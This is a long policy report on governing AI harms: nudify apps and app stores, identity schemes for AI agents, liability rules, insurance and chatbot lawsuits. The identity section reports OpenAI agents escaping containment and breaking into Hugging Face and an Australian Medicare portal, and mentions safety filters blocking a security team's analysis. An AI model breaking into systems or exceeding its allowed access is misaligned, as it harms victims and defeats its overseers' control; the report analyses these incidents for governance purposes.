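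In November, International Business Times' *Hundreds of Innocent-Looking AI Apps Secretly Hid Sexual Deepfake Tools* reported that WIRED and the European organisation AI Forensics had found a network of more than 400 linked apps and websites. At one point its operators were registering about 30 new app websites a week. Google had removed most of the apps before WIRED contacted it. Apple removed 19 afterwards and said the apps had changed since passing its review.

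### Why the download and revenue totals don't add up

Each of the Tech Transparency Project's reports gives totals from AppMagic, a company that estimates app sales.

| Report | Downloads | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| January | 705 million | $117 million |
| April | 483 million | $122 million |
| October | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion |

The January and April totals count each app's lifetime downloads, so they aren't evidence that a small trade suddenly became enormous. A lifetime total can't fall, so the drop between January and April must come from counting different apps. Some apps appear in more than one report, so adding the totals together would count some downloads more than once.

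Most of the increase in October probably has the same cause. The new search terms included ordinary ones for editing photos and making videos, which would bring up apps that are much more popular. The October apps averaged about $29 million in revenue each, compared with less than $2 million in January. AppMagic counts everything an app earns, including what someone pays to animate a holiday photo, and nobody has published the share that comes from fake nudes.

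Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, says Apple and Google made the $3.9 billion, but the project reports it as the apps' revenue. The stores take up to 30 percent of in-app purchases, so their share would be at most about $1.2 billion, and perhaps most of that came from harmless features.

### What the law adds

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, including one made with AI. Since May 2026, websites and apps that carry users' posts have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can penalise those that don't. The Act doesn't cover making the images, and it doesn't require a web host, an app store or a payment firm to cut off a nudify tool.

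Operators are hard to reach directly. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify sites in August 2024. Eighteen months later, he told Mantzarlis that 11 of the sites had shut down, at least in California, and two defendants had settled. His office was still trying to serve papers on another defendant. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue could identify only 14 companies behind the sites it studied, registered in places as far apart as Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles.

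In July 2026 Chiu turned to Apple and Google. According to TechSpot, his letters demanded that Apple remove eight apps from its store and Google remove five, and accused both companies of "aiding and abetting" the sale of illegal images. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026) reports that he gave them 28 days. American law generally protects app stores from liability for what other companies upload, so Chiu focused on the payments that Apple and Google process and take a share of.

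A 2025 California law allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation against those who help create or distribute sexual deepfakes. If a court treated every purchase as a violation, a store could face up to $250 million in penalties for 10,000 purchases. Apple said it had removed three of the apps and begun closing their developers' accounts. Google said it had already deleted hundreds of apps with such features. The deadline passed in mid-August, apparently without a lawsuit.

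Political pressure has also grown. Sherman notes that 47 state and territory attorneys general wrote to technology and financial companies about such material in August 2025. In May 2026, a coalition of 55 civil society groups asked attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google, according to EPIC (2026), a member of the coalition. *Tech Giants In Senators' Crosshairs Over 'Nudify' Apps Surge* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that three senators wrote to Apple, Google and Meta in November to ask why the companies' enforcement had failed.

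The European Union has gone further than American federal law by banning the tools themselves. In July 2026 it amended its AI Act to prohibit AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. A company that breaks the Act's prohibitions can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

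Like the Act's other prohibitions, the ban is aimed at those who supply or use an AI system, and payment firms normally do neither. But it may affect app stores and web hosts indirectly, because under the EU's Digital Services Act they can lose their protection from liability if they know about illegal content and leave it up. Someone can now report a nudify app as illegal in itself, instead of having to show what a particular customer did with it.

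### Were the companies unable to act, or unwilling?

The evidence suggests that banned AI tools get into app stores mainly because the stores make too little effort to keep them out. The Tech Transparency Project, which has far less money than Apple or Google, found dozens of these apps by searching for obvious words and trying the first results. Apple could have done the same at any time. It also sold advertisements that appeared in those searches, and it changed its written rules three days after the project asked for comment in October. Most of the known removals came after someone gave the stores a list of apps.

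The cost of checking is a likelier reason that the stores miss nudify apps than their share of the sales. For the January apps, 30 percent of lifetime revenue comes to about $35 million, less than Apple and Google together take in every hour. Checking is expensive because many face-swapping and photo-editing apps have lawful uses, so a reviewer has to try each one and test it again after each update. The stores have had little reason to pay for this, because until recently the main penalty for missing a nudify app was bad publicity.

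The network that AI Forensics found is the best evidence that effort alone wouldn't be enough. Google had removed most of the network's apps without being asked, but the operators were registering new websites for other apps every week. Even if both stores removed every such app, the websites would remain.

There is less evidence about web hosts, since Cloudflare and the others were still serving most of the sites. Hosts are probably weak chokepoints even when they try to block a site, because it can quickly move to another host. Payment firms can clearly change the behaviour of a company like Civitai, which wants to remain an ordinary business, but an anonymous operator who already accepts cryptocurrency has less reason to comply.

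Better measurements could help show whether banned tools stay available because these firms can't keep them out or because they are unwilling to. Researchers could run the same searches every month, with the same terms and number of results, and record how long a removed app takes to reappear under another name. They could also track what happens to nudify sites after complaints to their payment providers, as McCoy and colleagues did for counterfeit sellers. To find out whether users move from apps to websites, they would have to measure app downloads and website visits together. If removals cut downloads without a matching rise in website visits, it would be worth pressing the stores to remove more apps.

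The European ban offers a natural experiment. A researcher could run identical app store searches from accounts in Dublin and Boston before and after regulators issue their first fines. If the apps disappear in Dublin but remain in Boston, the stores could have removed them all along. If European visits to nudify websites also rise by as much as use of the apps falls, users have moved from the apps to the websites.

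## Can identity rules tie AI use to someone answerable?

Researchers could name only 14 companies behind the 181 nudify websites they studied. An operator who can't be identified has little to fear from a ban, because he can open another site without anyone connecting it to the last one. Identity rules try to prevent this by requiring someone to give a name before the use begins. These rules are harder to write for AI agents, which may act for hours without their users and call on other agents that the users have never heard of.

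### Whose identity?

An identity rule can require a check on the person who opens an account, the agent that acts, or the legal person (a human being or an organisation) who answers for the result. Suppose Priya, an office manager, opens an account with an AI company for the dental practice where she works, and an agent uses it to order supplies that the practice pays for. If the agent orders 500 boxes of gloves instead of five, the supplier can't learn from Priya's passport which piece of software made the mistake or whether the practice has to pay for the extra boxes.

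| What the rule checks | Typical evidence | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The person who opens the account | Passport, company record, payment card | Whether that person, an agent or a thief is using the account |
| The agent | A signed digital credential | Who is responsible for the agent |
| The legal person who answers | Company register, contract | Which agent acted, and on what instructions |

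Egan and Heim proposed that cloud companies check their customers, and the nationality bar that Anthropic could not apply in June 2026 also concerned customers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes tools that would cover the agent and whoever is answerable for it.

Identity binding means authenticating a legal identity, such as a person's or a company's, and linking it to an agent or to the agent's actions. A trusted intermediary could keep the link private and release the identity only for legal action, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

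Certification covers making, verifying and revoking claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use, how much it may do without human approval and how it handles sensitive data.

An agent ID uniquely identifies one instance of an agent, meaning a model running for a particular user with its own history, memory and tools. The ID can also carry the agent's certificates and a link to its bound identity. Chan and colleagues identify instances rather than models because two copies of the same model can have different users and behave differently. A website that wants to block one misbehaving agent shouldn't have to block everyone else who uses that model.

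An agent ID works like a car's number plate, binding the ID to an owner works like the vehicle register, and certification works like a roadworthiness test. Certification is the least dependable of the three for agents, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee an agent's behaviour. Certifiers can also be careless, as when TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did no checking. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study which found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were significantly less trustworthy than others, presumably because dubious sites had more use for a seal.

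### One purchase through a register of agents

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a compulsory registration scheme. It distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties each action by an AI to a human, from "thick" identity, which tells AI agents apart. To establish both, it proposes a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued.

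An agent could act for an A-corp only with a digital credential that uses a pair of keys. The agent signs a request with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key but cannot use that key to forge one. Browsers already check websites in a similar way. Under this scheme, an order from Priya's dental practice might go as follows:

1. The owner of the practice sets up an A-corp. A national register records its number, its owner and its public keys.
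2. An AI manager holds the A-corp's master key. It gives a purchasing agent a token that allows purchases of supplies up to $100 and expires on Friday.
3. The purchasing agent finds gloves for $80 and sends a supplier the order with its signed credential.
4. The supplier's software checks the signature against the register and the order against the token's limits. Arbel and colleagues expect this to take 100 to 300 milliseconds.
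5. The supplier ships the gloves and the A-corp owes the money. It cannot argue that the agent exceeded its role, because the law would recognise only the A-corp.

If the gloves cost $120, the check fails, just as a card payment fails above the cardholder's limit. If the order turns out to be part of a fraud, investigators can trace the token to the master key and then to the owner.

If the agent has no credential, the supplier has to refuse the order. Arbel and colleagues suggest that a supplier who failed to check could share liability for any harm. Unregistered agents would lose access to ordinary banks and payment systems, and anyone who presented a forged credential could face civil or criminal penalties.

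They want the scheme to be compulsory because they don't expect the market to be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, and an agent can lie about whom it works for. Some sellers would rather not know who their customers are, and even an honest seller may dislike the cost of checking and the lost sales.

The main loophole is that the new duty applies only to agents. A person who buys gloves for herself would face no extra checks, so an agent without a credential can try to pass as a person by filling in the ordinary order form. Chan and colleagues point out that the puzzles websites use to tell people from software are unreliable. They suggest that websites give agents a separate channel, where an ID could be compulsory, and make it faster to encourage its use. This would suit honest owners, but a fraudster could still have an agent use the slower order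 form.

Naming the owner also does little good if the owner could not have prevented the harm. Arbel and colleagues would therefore let courts take an A-corp's assets, because they expect its agents to avoid losing the money and compute they need to pursue any goal. Arbel and colleagues also expect the agents in charge to share control only with agents that have the same goals, and badly run A-corps to go broke. These predictions come from economic theory, and the paper offers no test of them with real agents. By default, the owner would lose only their stake in the A-corp, so liability law would have to settle who pays for larger harms.

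### Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site many developers use to share models, and into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. In both cases the agents were working for OpenAI itself, so a check on the account holder would have identified only OpenAI. The victims had no way to tell that the intruders were AI agents, or whose they were.

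The agents attacked Hugging Face on 11 July and seem to have been active on the open internet for several days before anyone stopped them, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous agent but did not know who was responsible (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

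OpenAI got in touch that day to ask whether the attack had affected it. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* relays the company's account of what came next. On 19 July, its staff began investigating a breach of OpenAI's own systems. When they contacted Hugging Face about their findings the next day, they realised both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), gave further details at a security conference on 5 August and in a 37-page report on 26 August.

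The Australian break-in happened earlier but came to light later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) takes its dates from documents a minister gave to parliament. An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered Medicare's statistics portal at about 4 or 5 am on 19 June. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the date as 18 June, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. It was still 18 June in the United States at the time. The agent retrieved public and non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

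OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email on 11 September and confirmed the problem on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived, and Albanese announced it in New York on 23 September.

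| Delay | Length | Could an agent ID have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's recognition of its role | 9 days | Probably, if the ID had appeared in network traffic or logs |
| OpenAI's recognition to its public statement | 1 day | No |
| Medicare break-in to OpenAI's record of it | Up to 54 days | Perhaps, if someone had been looking |
| OpenAI's record to its email | At least 29 days | No; OpenAI already knew |
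| Email to a member of staff reading it | About 36 hours | No |
| Email to Albanese's announcement | About two weeks | No |

An agent that has escaped from a test environment will not reliably present its ID. An ID would have helped Hugging Face only if it came from OpenAI's network, which could in principle label all traffic from its agents whether or not they cooperated. But OpenAI did not intend these agents to be on the open internet, and a company might not label traffic it doesn't expect.

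IDs in OpenAI's own logs are a better prospect. If the logs showed which agent had contacted which website, an engineer could have found the answer on 16 July by searching them for Hugging Face. But OpenAI may already have had adequate logs that nobody thought to search.

Nobody at Services Australia noticed the break-in, so nobody would have looked up an ID. However, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. If the institute had reported the agent's ID and Services Australia had blocked it, the break-in might not have happened. Chan and colleagues hope that IDs will help detect incidents like this, which affect several organisations, but that would also require a system for sharing reports within minutes.

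A legal deadline for telling victims would have directly addressed the wait of at least 29 days before OpenAI's email, which had nothing to do with identification. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the delay and said investigators would also look at why government systems had missed the breach.

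### Which identity standards and access programmes exist?

Nothing like the A-corp register is in operation, but companies already use several technical standards to identify agents and control what they can access. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) lists the main ones.

| Standard or product | What it does |
|---|---|
| OAuth 2.1 | Lets a user give an agent limited access to an account without sharing the password |
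| SPIFFE | Gives a running program an identity that other programs can verify |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Helps a company manage the identities of its agents |
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Connects an agent to tools and data |
| Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A) | Lets agents find one another, communicate and hand over tasks |

A company can use these to establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system. Blycha and colleagues argue that the company cannot use them to establish who is legally responsible for the agent, or whether that person validly gave it authority. They propose their own register to establish both.

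Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, see a similar weakness in A2A, a protocol Google published in April 2025. Each agent publishes a card that lists its abilities and how to authenticate with it. But when an agent hands a task to another company's agent, the protocol does not yet create a verifiable record of who is accountable. OAuth's problem is narrower. Each token works for only one service, and OAuth cannot link what an agent does on one website with what it does on another, or link a helper agent with the agent that created it.

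The record-keeping would be considerable. Kurtz and Krawiecka report that machine identities, which include automated workflows and service accounts as well as AI agents, outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1. The US government's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence began a project on agent identity in 2026, which they see as a sign that official standards are coming.

Tiered access instead uses identity checks to decide in advance who may use abilities that a developer withholds from the public. For example, the public might get the ordinary model, vetted security researchers a version that can write exploits, and a few organisations the most dangerous version. Anthropic's Project Glasswing works roughly like this, and OpenAI runs what it calls a trusted access programme.

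Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme only after the July attack. Its security team had tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the models' safety filters blocked the work, according to The Record. The team therefore turned to an open-weight model. If Hugging Face had joined before the attack, it could have used OpenAI's models without those filters. But a developer can't predict which organisations will be attacked, so it has to vet many that will never need the access. It also has to decide whether to give access to organisations such as a small hospital, which may badly need the help but have nobody who can keep a powerful hacking tool secure.

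### Borrowed names and private copies

An employee's password can still be stolen after their organisation has been vetted. Suppose a trusted access programme admits 200 organisations with 500 users each, and attackers take over one account in 10,000 every year. They would gain access to the unrestricted model through ten accounts a year, each in the name of someone who had passed every check.

Limits on each credential can reduce the damage from theft, but a spending limit on each order doesn't cap the total loss. If Priya's purchasing agent may spend up to $100 per order, a thief who has its token and places an order every minute can spend $6,000 in an hour. A limit of $100 across all orders would hold the loss to $100. The A-corp's manager can also revoke a stolen token once someone notices the theft. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that IDs also create a further risk, because a leaked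 log of agents' activity would help attackers pick out valuable targets.

People can also lend their names willingly. A fraudster could pay a student to register an A-corp for him. Investigators would then find only the student, but that is more than they have now, and the student may know who paid. Identity binding also makes it harder for one person to pose as many. Chan and colleagues mention a man who cheated Spotify out of millions of dollars by using fake accounts to stream computer-generated music. If each account had needed a real person's identity, he would have had to recruit a person or steal an identity for each one.

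Identity rules are harder to apply to private copies, because nobody issues an ID to an open-weight model that a person runs on his own computer, and he can remove any label its developer put in. Arbel and colleagues reply that an agent without an A-corp would be "effectively unbanked", might find few lawful sellers of compute, and could not make enforceable contracts.

Registration works well for agents that need to do business with law-abiding companies, but poorly for an agent that writes fraudulent emails or makes fake nudes on its owner's machine, because that agent buys nothing and its victims never ask for a credential. Registration would also be somewhat less effective if agents could obtain compute without paying for it. Blycha and colleagues cite a warning from Anthropic in October 2026 that models may be capable of copying themselves without access to a data centre.

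### What identity checks cost honest users

Linking an agent to a person's name can deter people from using it, even if the link is confidential. Chan and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity can threaten personal safety, discourage whistleblowing and make people less willing to express new ideas. They conclude that identity binding may be wrong for some uses of agents. A nurse who asks an agent to help her report unsafe practices at her hospital has good reason to worry about who holds her name, even if the law requires it to be kept confidential.

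Arbel and colleagues compare their credential to a payment card. The shop sees that the card is valid, but the issuer withholds the cardholder's name unless legal process requires its release. But they also want A-corps to disclose their owners, and changes of ownership to be recorded publicly, as with land. A shop with the A-corp's number could then look up its owners. For the comparison with cards to hold, the register would have to keep owners' names from the public.

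If an agent shows the same ID everywhere, the ID can reveal a lot about its user even without a name. By combining their records, several businesses could learn that one agent had bought a pregnancy test, booked a clinic and looked for a divorce lawyer. Agents could instead show each business a different number, which only the register could connect to the others. But then the two Australian agencies would have seen different numbers, and neither could have recognised the other's intruder without the register's help.

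Strict checks also exclude people with no official proof of identity, whom the World Bank estimates at around 800 million. Others, such as refugees and people without a fixed address, may have documents that an automated check rejects. Under the A-corp scheme, both groups could still buy things themselves but might not be able to have an agent do it for them. That may be a minor inconvenience today, but it would be a serious one for a blind person who relied on an agent to use websites, or for anyone if businesses began to design their services mainly for agents.

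Arbel and colleagues describe a lighter version of their scheme that would apply only in fields such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure. It would exempt most everyday uses, and many businesses in those fields already check their customers' identities. The rules could also allow people to run agents without identification below a low spending limit, as some countries do with prepaid cards. A fraudster could collect a hundred such agents, so the limit would have to reflect what they could do together.

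## Can liability law put pressure on the right party?

A register could name the owner of an AI agent, but a court would still have to decide whether that owner pays for the damage. A licence or a closed account stops a use in advance. Liability law leaves the company free to go ahead and makes it pay afterwards if someone gets hurt, so it works through the expected cost:

expected liability = chance of harm × size of harm × chance that the victim sues and wins

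A company has reason to take any precaution that lowers the damages it expects to pay by more than the precaution costs. Officials don't need to know in advance which precautions work, which is useful when the technology changes every few months. But if only one victim in ten wins, the company has reason to act as if the harm were a tenth of its true size.

### One bad answer

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts an assistant on its website to answer questions about medicines. The assistant runs on a model that the chain rents from a developer. A customer with epilepsy asks how to stop taking her tablets, and the assistant gives her a plan for stopping much too fast. She has a seizure, falls and suffers losses of $1 million.

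Under negligence, a defendant pays if it failed to take reasonable care and this caused the harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a defendant is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. Suppose bad advice of this kind injures two of the pharmacy's customers in an average year, at $1 million each. The pharmacy could prevent 90 percent of these injuries by sending every question about changing a dose to a human pharmacist. This would cost $200,000 a year and prevent $1.8 million of harm, so the pharmacy was negligent not to do this. The developer could prevent as many injuries by retraining its model to refuse such questions from everyone, but that would cost it $3 million a year, partly because doctors would lose useful answers. If the court considers only this pharmacy's customers, the developer behaved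 reasonably.

Strict liability makes a defendant pay for harm without proof that it was careless. Manufacturers are often strictly liable for defective products. When several defendants are responsible, joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole sum from any one of them. That defendant can then recover the others' shares from them. Without joint and several liability, each defendant owes only its own share.

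The table shows who would bear the $1 million under each rule. Where both companies are responsible, the amounts are based on the court putting 70 percent of the blame on the pharmacy.

| Rule | Pharmacy bears | Developer bears | What the customer gets if the pharmacy has only $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, only the pharmacy careless | $1 million | Nothing | $100,000 |
| Negligence, both careless, separate shares | $700,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 |
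| Negligence, both careless, joint and several | $700,000 | $300,000 | $1 million, of which the developer pays $900,000 |
| Strict liability for the pharmacy alone | $1 million | Nothing | $100,000 |
| Strict liability for the developer alone | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |

A long-standing principle puts the cost of a harm on the least-cost avoider, the party able to prevent it most cheaply. In this example, that is the pharmacy. But if 50 companies have built health assistants on the same model and each needs its own $200,000 safeguard, together they would spend $10 million to do what the developer could do for $3 million. The developer becomes the least-cost avoider once more than 15 companies share the problem. A court hearing one customer's claim may never learn how many companies share it.

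Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) discuss a similar case of false medical information in *Mapping AI Policy* and expect reasonable people to disagree about who could have prevented it most cheaply. They suggest looking first to developers and deployers for unpredictable errors, and to the user for deliberate misuse. For material that is harmful in any context, such as images of child sexual abuse, they think joint and several liability along the whole chain may be appropriate.

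### What each party could see

| Party | What it probably knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | That its model sometimes gives wrong advice about doses | Retrain the model, or warn its customers |
| Pharmacy | That people would ask about their own medicines | Test the assistant, or add a human check |
| Cloud provider | How much computing the assistant used | Shut it down, with no obvious reason to |
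| Customer | Her illness and her dose | Ask her doctor |

No one in the table knew both that the model was unreliable about doses and that this customer was about to rely on it. Legal researchers call the limit of what a company can know about its "accountability horizon". A company knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms those deal with, but usually little beyond that. If the pharmacy bought its assistant from a software company, it may not even know whose model the assistant uses. The developer may have the software company as a customer and never have heard of the pharmacy.

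*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why companies don't pass warnings down the chain. They keep what they know about risks confidential, they may not realise that they have created a risk, and some risks appear only when one company's technology is combined with another's. System prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question, can create this third kind of risk. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in the chain can add its own prompt but sees only its own. A developer's instruction to be as helpful as possible and a pharmacy's instruction to sound confident could be harmless separately but dangerous together.

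Reed and colleagues conclude that the business using the AI should remain primarily responsible, with developers and deployers sharing responsibility according to what they knew and controlled. Microsoft helped to fund their work, and the conclusion suits a company that supplies AI to other businesses, but the argument doesn't depend on who paid for it. A court would have difficulty applying this approach because it would have to reconstruct what each company knew. Cen and colleagues consider mapping the supply chain a necessary step towards accountability. Their map can help a victim find the companies involved, but it doesn't show what happened inside them.

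### How nuclear law puts the bill in one place

Nuclear law avoids most of this inquiry by channelling, which means placing all liability for an accident on one party. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant is strictly liable and, with narrow exceptions, nobody else is. A victim doesn't have to find out whether a valve's designer, manufacturer or installer caused it to fail. In return, the operator's liability can be capped, but the operator must hold insurance or other security to cover it.

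Suppliers wanted this arrangement because without it, a company that sold a valve for a few thousand dollars could face ruin. Insurers wanted it too, since they could commit all their capacity to one policy instead of dividing it among policies for every supplier. India's 2010 law let operators recover money from suppliers in some circumstances, and American and French companies held back from building reactors there.

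The United States gets a similar result in a different way. Under its Price-Anderson Act of 1957, victims can still sue a supplier, but the operator's insurance covers whoever is liable. Each site carries about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owner of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a surcharge, bringing the total available to about $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a financial interest in how safely the others run their plants.

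Some nuclear accidents have cost far less than the insurance available, and others far more. Insurers paid about $71 million for the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. For the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the operator had insurance or security of 120 billion yen, but compensation has since passed 10 trillion yen, more than 80 times as much. Japan sets no limit on an operator's liability, but the company could pay only because the government lent it the money.

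### Should the developer or the deployer pay?

Cristian Trout, a researcher on AI and insurance, proposed in 2024 that developers should carry strict, exclusive but limited liability for AI catastrophes, with compulsory insurance like that required of nuclear operators. There are few leading developers, they have more money than most of their customers, and one correction to a model can protect everyone who uses it. Under the proposal, a victim would also know whom to sue.

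The nuclear comparison does not fit developers perfectly. A nuclear operator runs a plant that another company designed, so its closest equivalent in AI is often the deployer, and the developer is closer to the protected supplier. A developer that hosts its own model also runs it and so is more like an operator, while the developer of an open-weight model is only the designer.

Exclusive liability for developers would also remove the deployer's reason to be careful. The pharmacy could save $200,000 a year by dropping its human check, and the developer would pay for the $1.8 million of extra injuries. The developer could require the check by contract and inspect for it, but it would have to do this for thousands of customers in trades it doesn't understand. It might instead ban medical uses or raise prices for everyone, including people who use the model for low-risk tasks such as writing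 poems.

The case for holding deployers liable starts with the fact that they know how the system is used and who uses it. They are also easy to find. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 812 Canadian dollars after the chatbot on its website gave the wrong refund rules for bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and did not need to ask who had built the software.

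A small deployer, however, may be unable to pay for a serious injury or to examine the model it rents. It could demand that the developer share the cost, but a developer's standard contract usually disclaims most liability, and a local pharmacy has little power to negotiate. If pharmacies alone paid, the developer would feel pressure only when they switched to a safer model, and to do that they would need to know which model was safer.

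For ordinary injuries, joint and several liability seems better than either form of channelling, because it keeps both the developer and the deployer interested in safety and gives the victim someone who can pay. Exclusive liability for the developer makes more sense for a disaster that is caused by the model itself and is too large for any deployer to cover.

### Europe's new directive

The European Union has chosen something close to joint and several strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. The pharmacy would be strictly liable if it marketed a defective assistant as its own product. The developer would also be liable if its model was a defective component and caused the assistant's defect. Neither can use a contract to exclude a victim's rights under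 the directive.

A victim must still prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can then try to prove the opposite. A company can also be liable for defects that arise after the sale from its software updates, or from its failure to provide security updates.

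The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so Air Canada's passenger could not have used it. It may also not cover harm caused by bad advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Under the new directive, information is likewise not a product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is information, and a patient would reply that the software that produced it was defective, but the courts have not yet settled the question.

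A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims who had to prove fault, for example in a discrimination claim. It would have let courts presume a link between a company's breach of duty and what its AI did. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so these claims still depend on each country's law.

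### The American chatbot cases

American courts are working out similar questions case by case. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to continue her lawsuit against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle that case and several others, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling, and it does not bind other judges.

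The largest group of cases concerns ChatGPT. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a California court coordinated 12 cases claiming that the chatbot reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. One was brought by the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. They rely partly on strict product liability, arguing that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. OpenAI denies responsibility and attributes any harm to Raine's misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

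More cases have followed, and apparently none had reached a verdict by early December. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, filed three in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. OpenAI has failed to stop a separate federal suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

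In Florida, OpenAI is contesting the basis of these claims. It asked a federal court in October to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If the court agrees that ChatGPT is not a product, the families would have to rely on negligence or other claims. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by saying that the AI acted autonomously.

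On 14 October, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, claiming that the company advertised ChatGPT as safe although the chatbot's design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). A state that sues over misleading marketing often doesn't have to prove that the product injured a particular person, and that proof is the hardest part of the families' cases.

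In most of these suits, OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer. The suits may establish whether a chatbot is a product, but they will do little to settle how a developer and a separate deployer, such as a pharmacy, should divide liability.

### When the damage is more than the company is worth

A company cannot pay more than it has. If it is worth W and might cause damage D with probability p, it expects to pay at most

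p × the smaller of W and D

A start-up worth $50 million might have a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the start-up expects to pay only $500,000 because it can't pay more than it is worth. A safety measure that costs $2 million and halves the risk would prevent $5 million of expected harm. The start-up would save only $250,000 by buying it, so it won't. A company worth $1 billion would save the full $5 million, so it would. Raising the damages to $10 billion would not change the start-up's decision.

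A defendant can quickly run out of money. Character.AI, once valued at a billion dollars, declared bankruptcy in October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of minors and serious trouble earning revenue (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). An American bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against the company and leaves people with unpaid claims waiting alongside its other creditors. The lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy, but people harmed by the chatbots who had not yet settled are now less likely to be paid.

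Compulsory insurance could restore the start-up's incentive. If the start-up had to hold $1 billion of cover, a fair premium would be about $10 million a year before the insurer's costs, and the safety measure would cut that to $5 million. This works only if an insurer is willing to sell the policy and can tell whether the start-up has taken the measure.

### What insurers will cover

Some insurers do sell cover for AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered policies that pay when an AI system performs worse than its maker promised, and Armilla, a specialist firm, sells similar cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. An ordinary liability policy may also cover an injury that involves AI if it has no exclusion for such injuries.

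Insurers are increasingly drafting clauses that exclude AI risks from their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional clauses for general business policies. These exclude injuries and damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much wider "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. It is unclear how many customers have such clauses, since each insurer decides whether to use them. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though another of its sources put the figure much lower.

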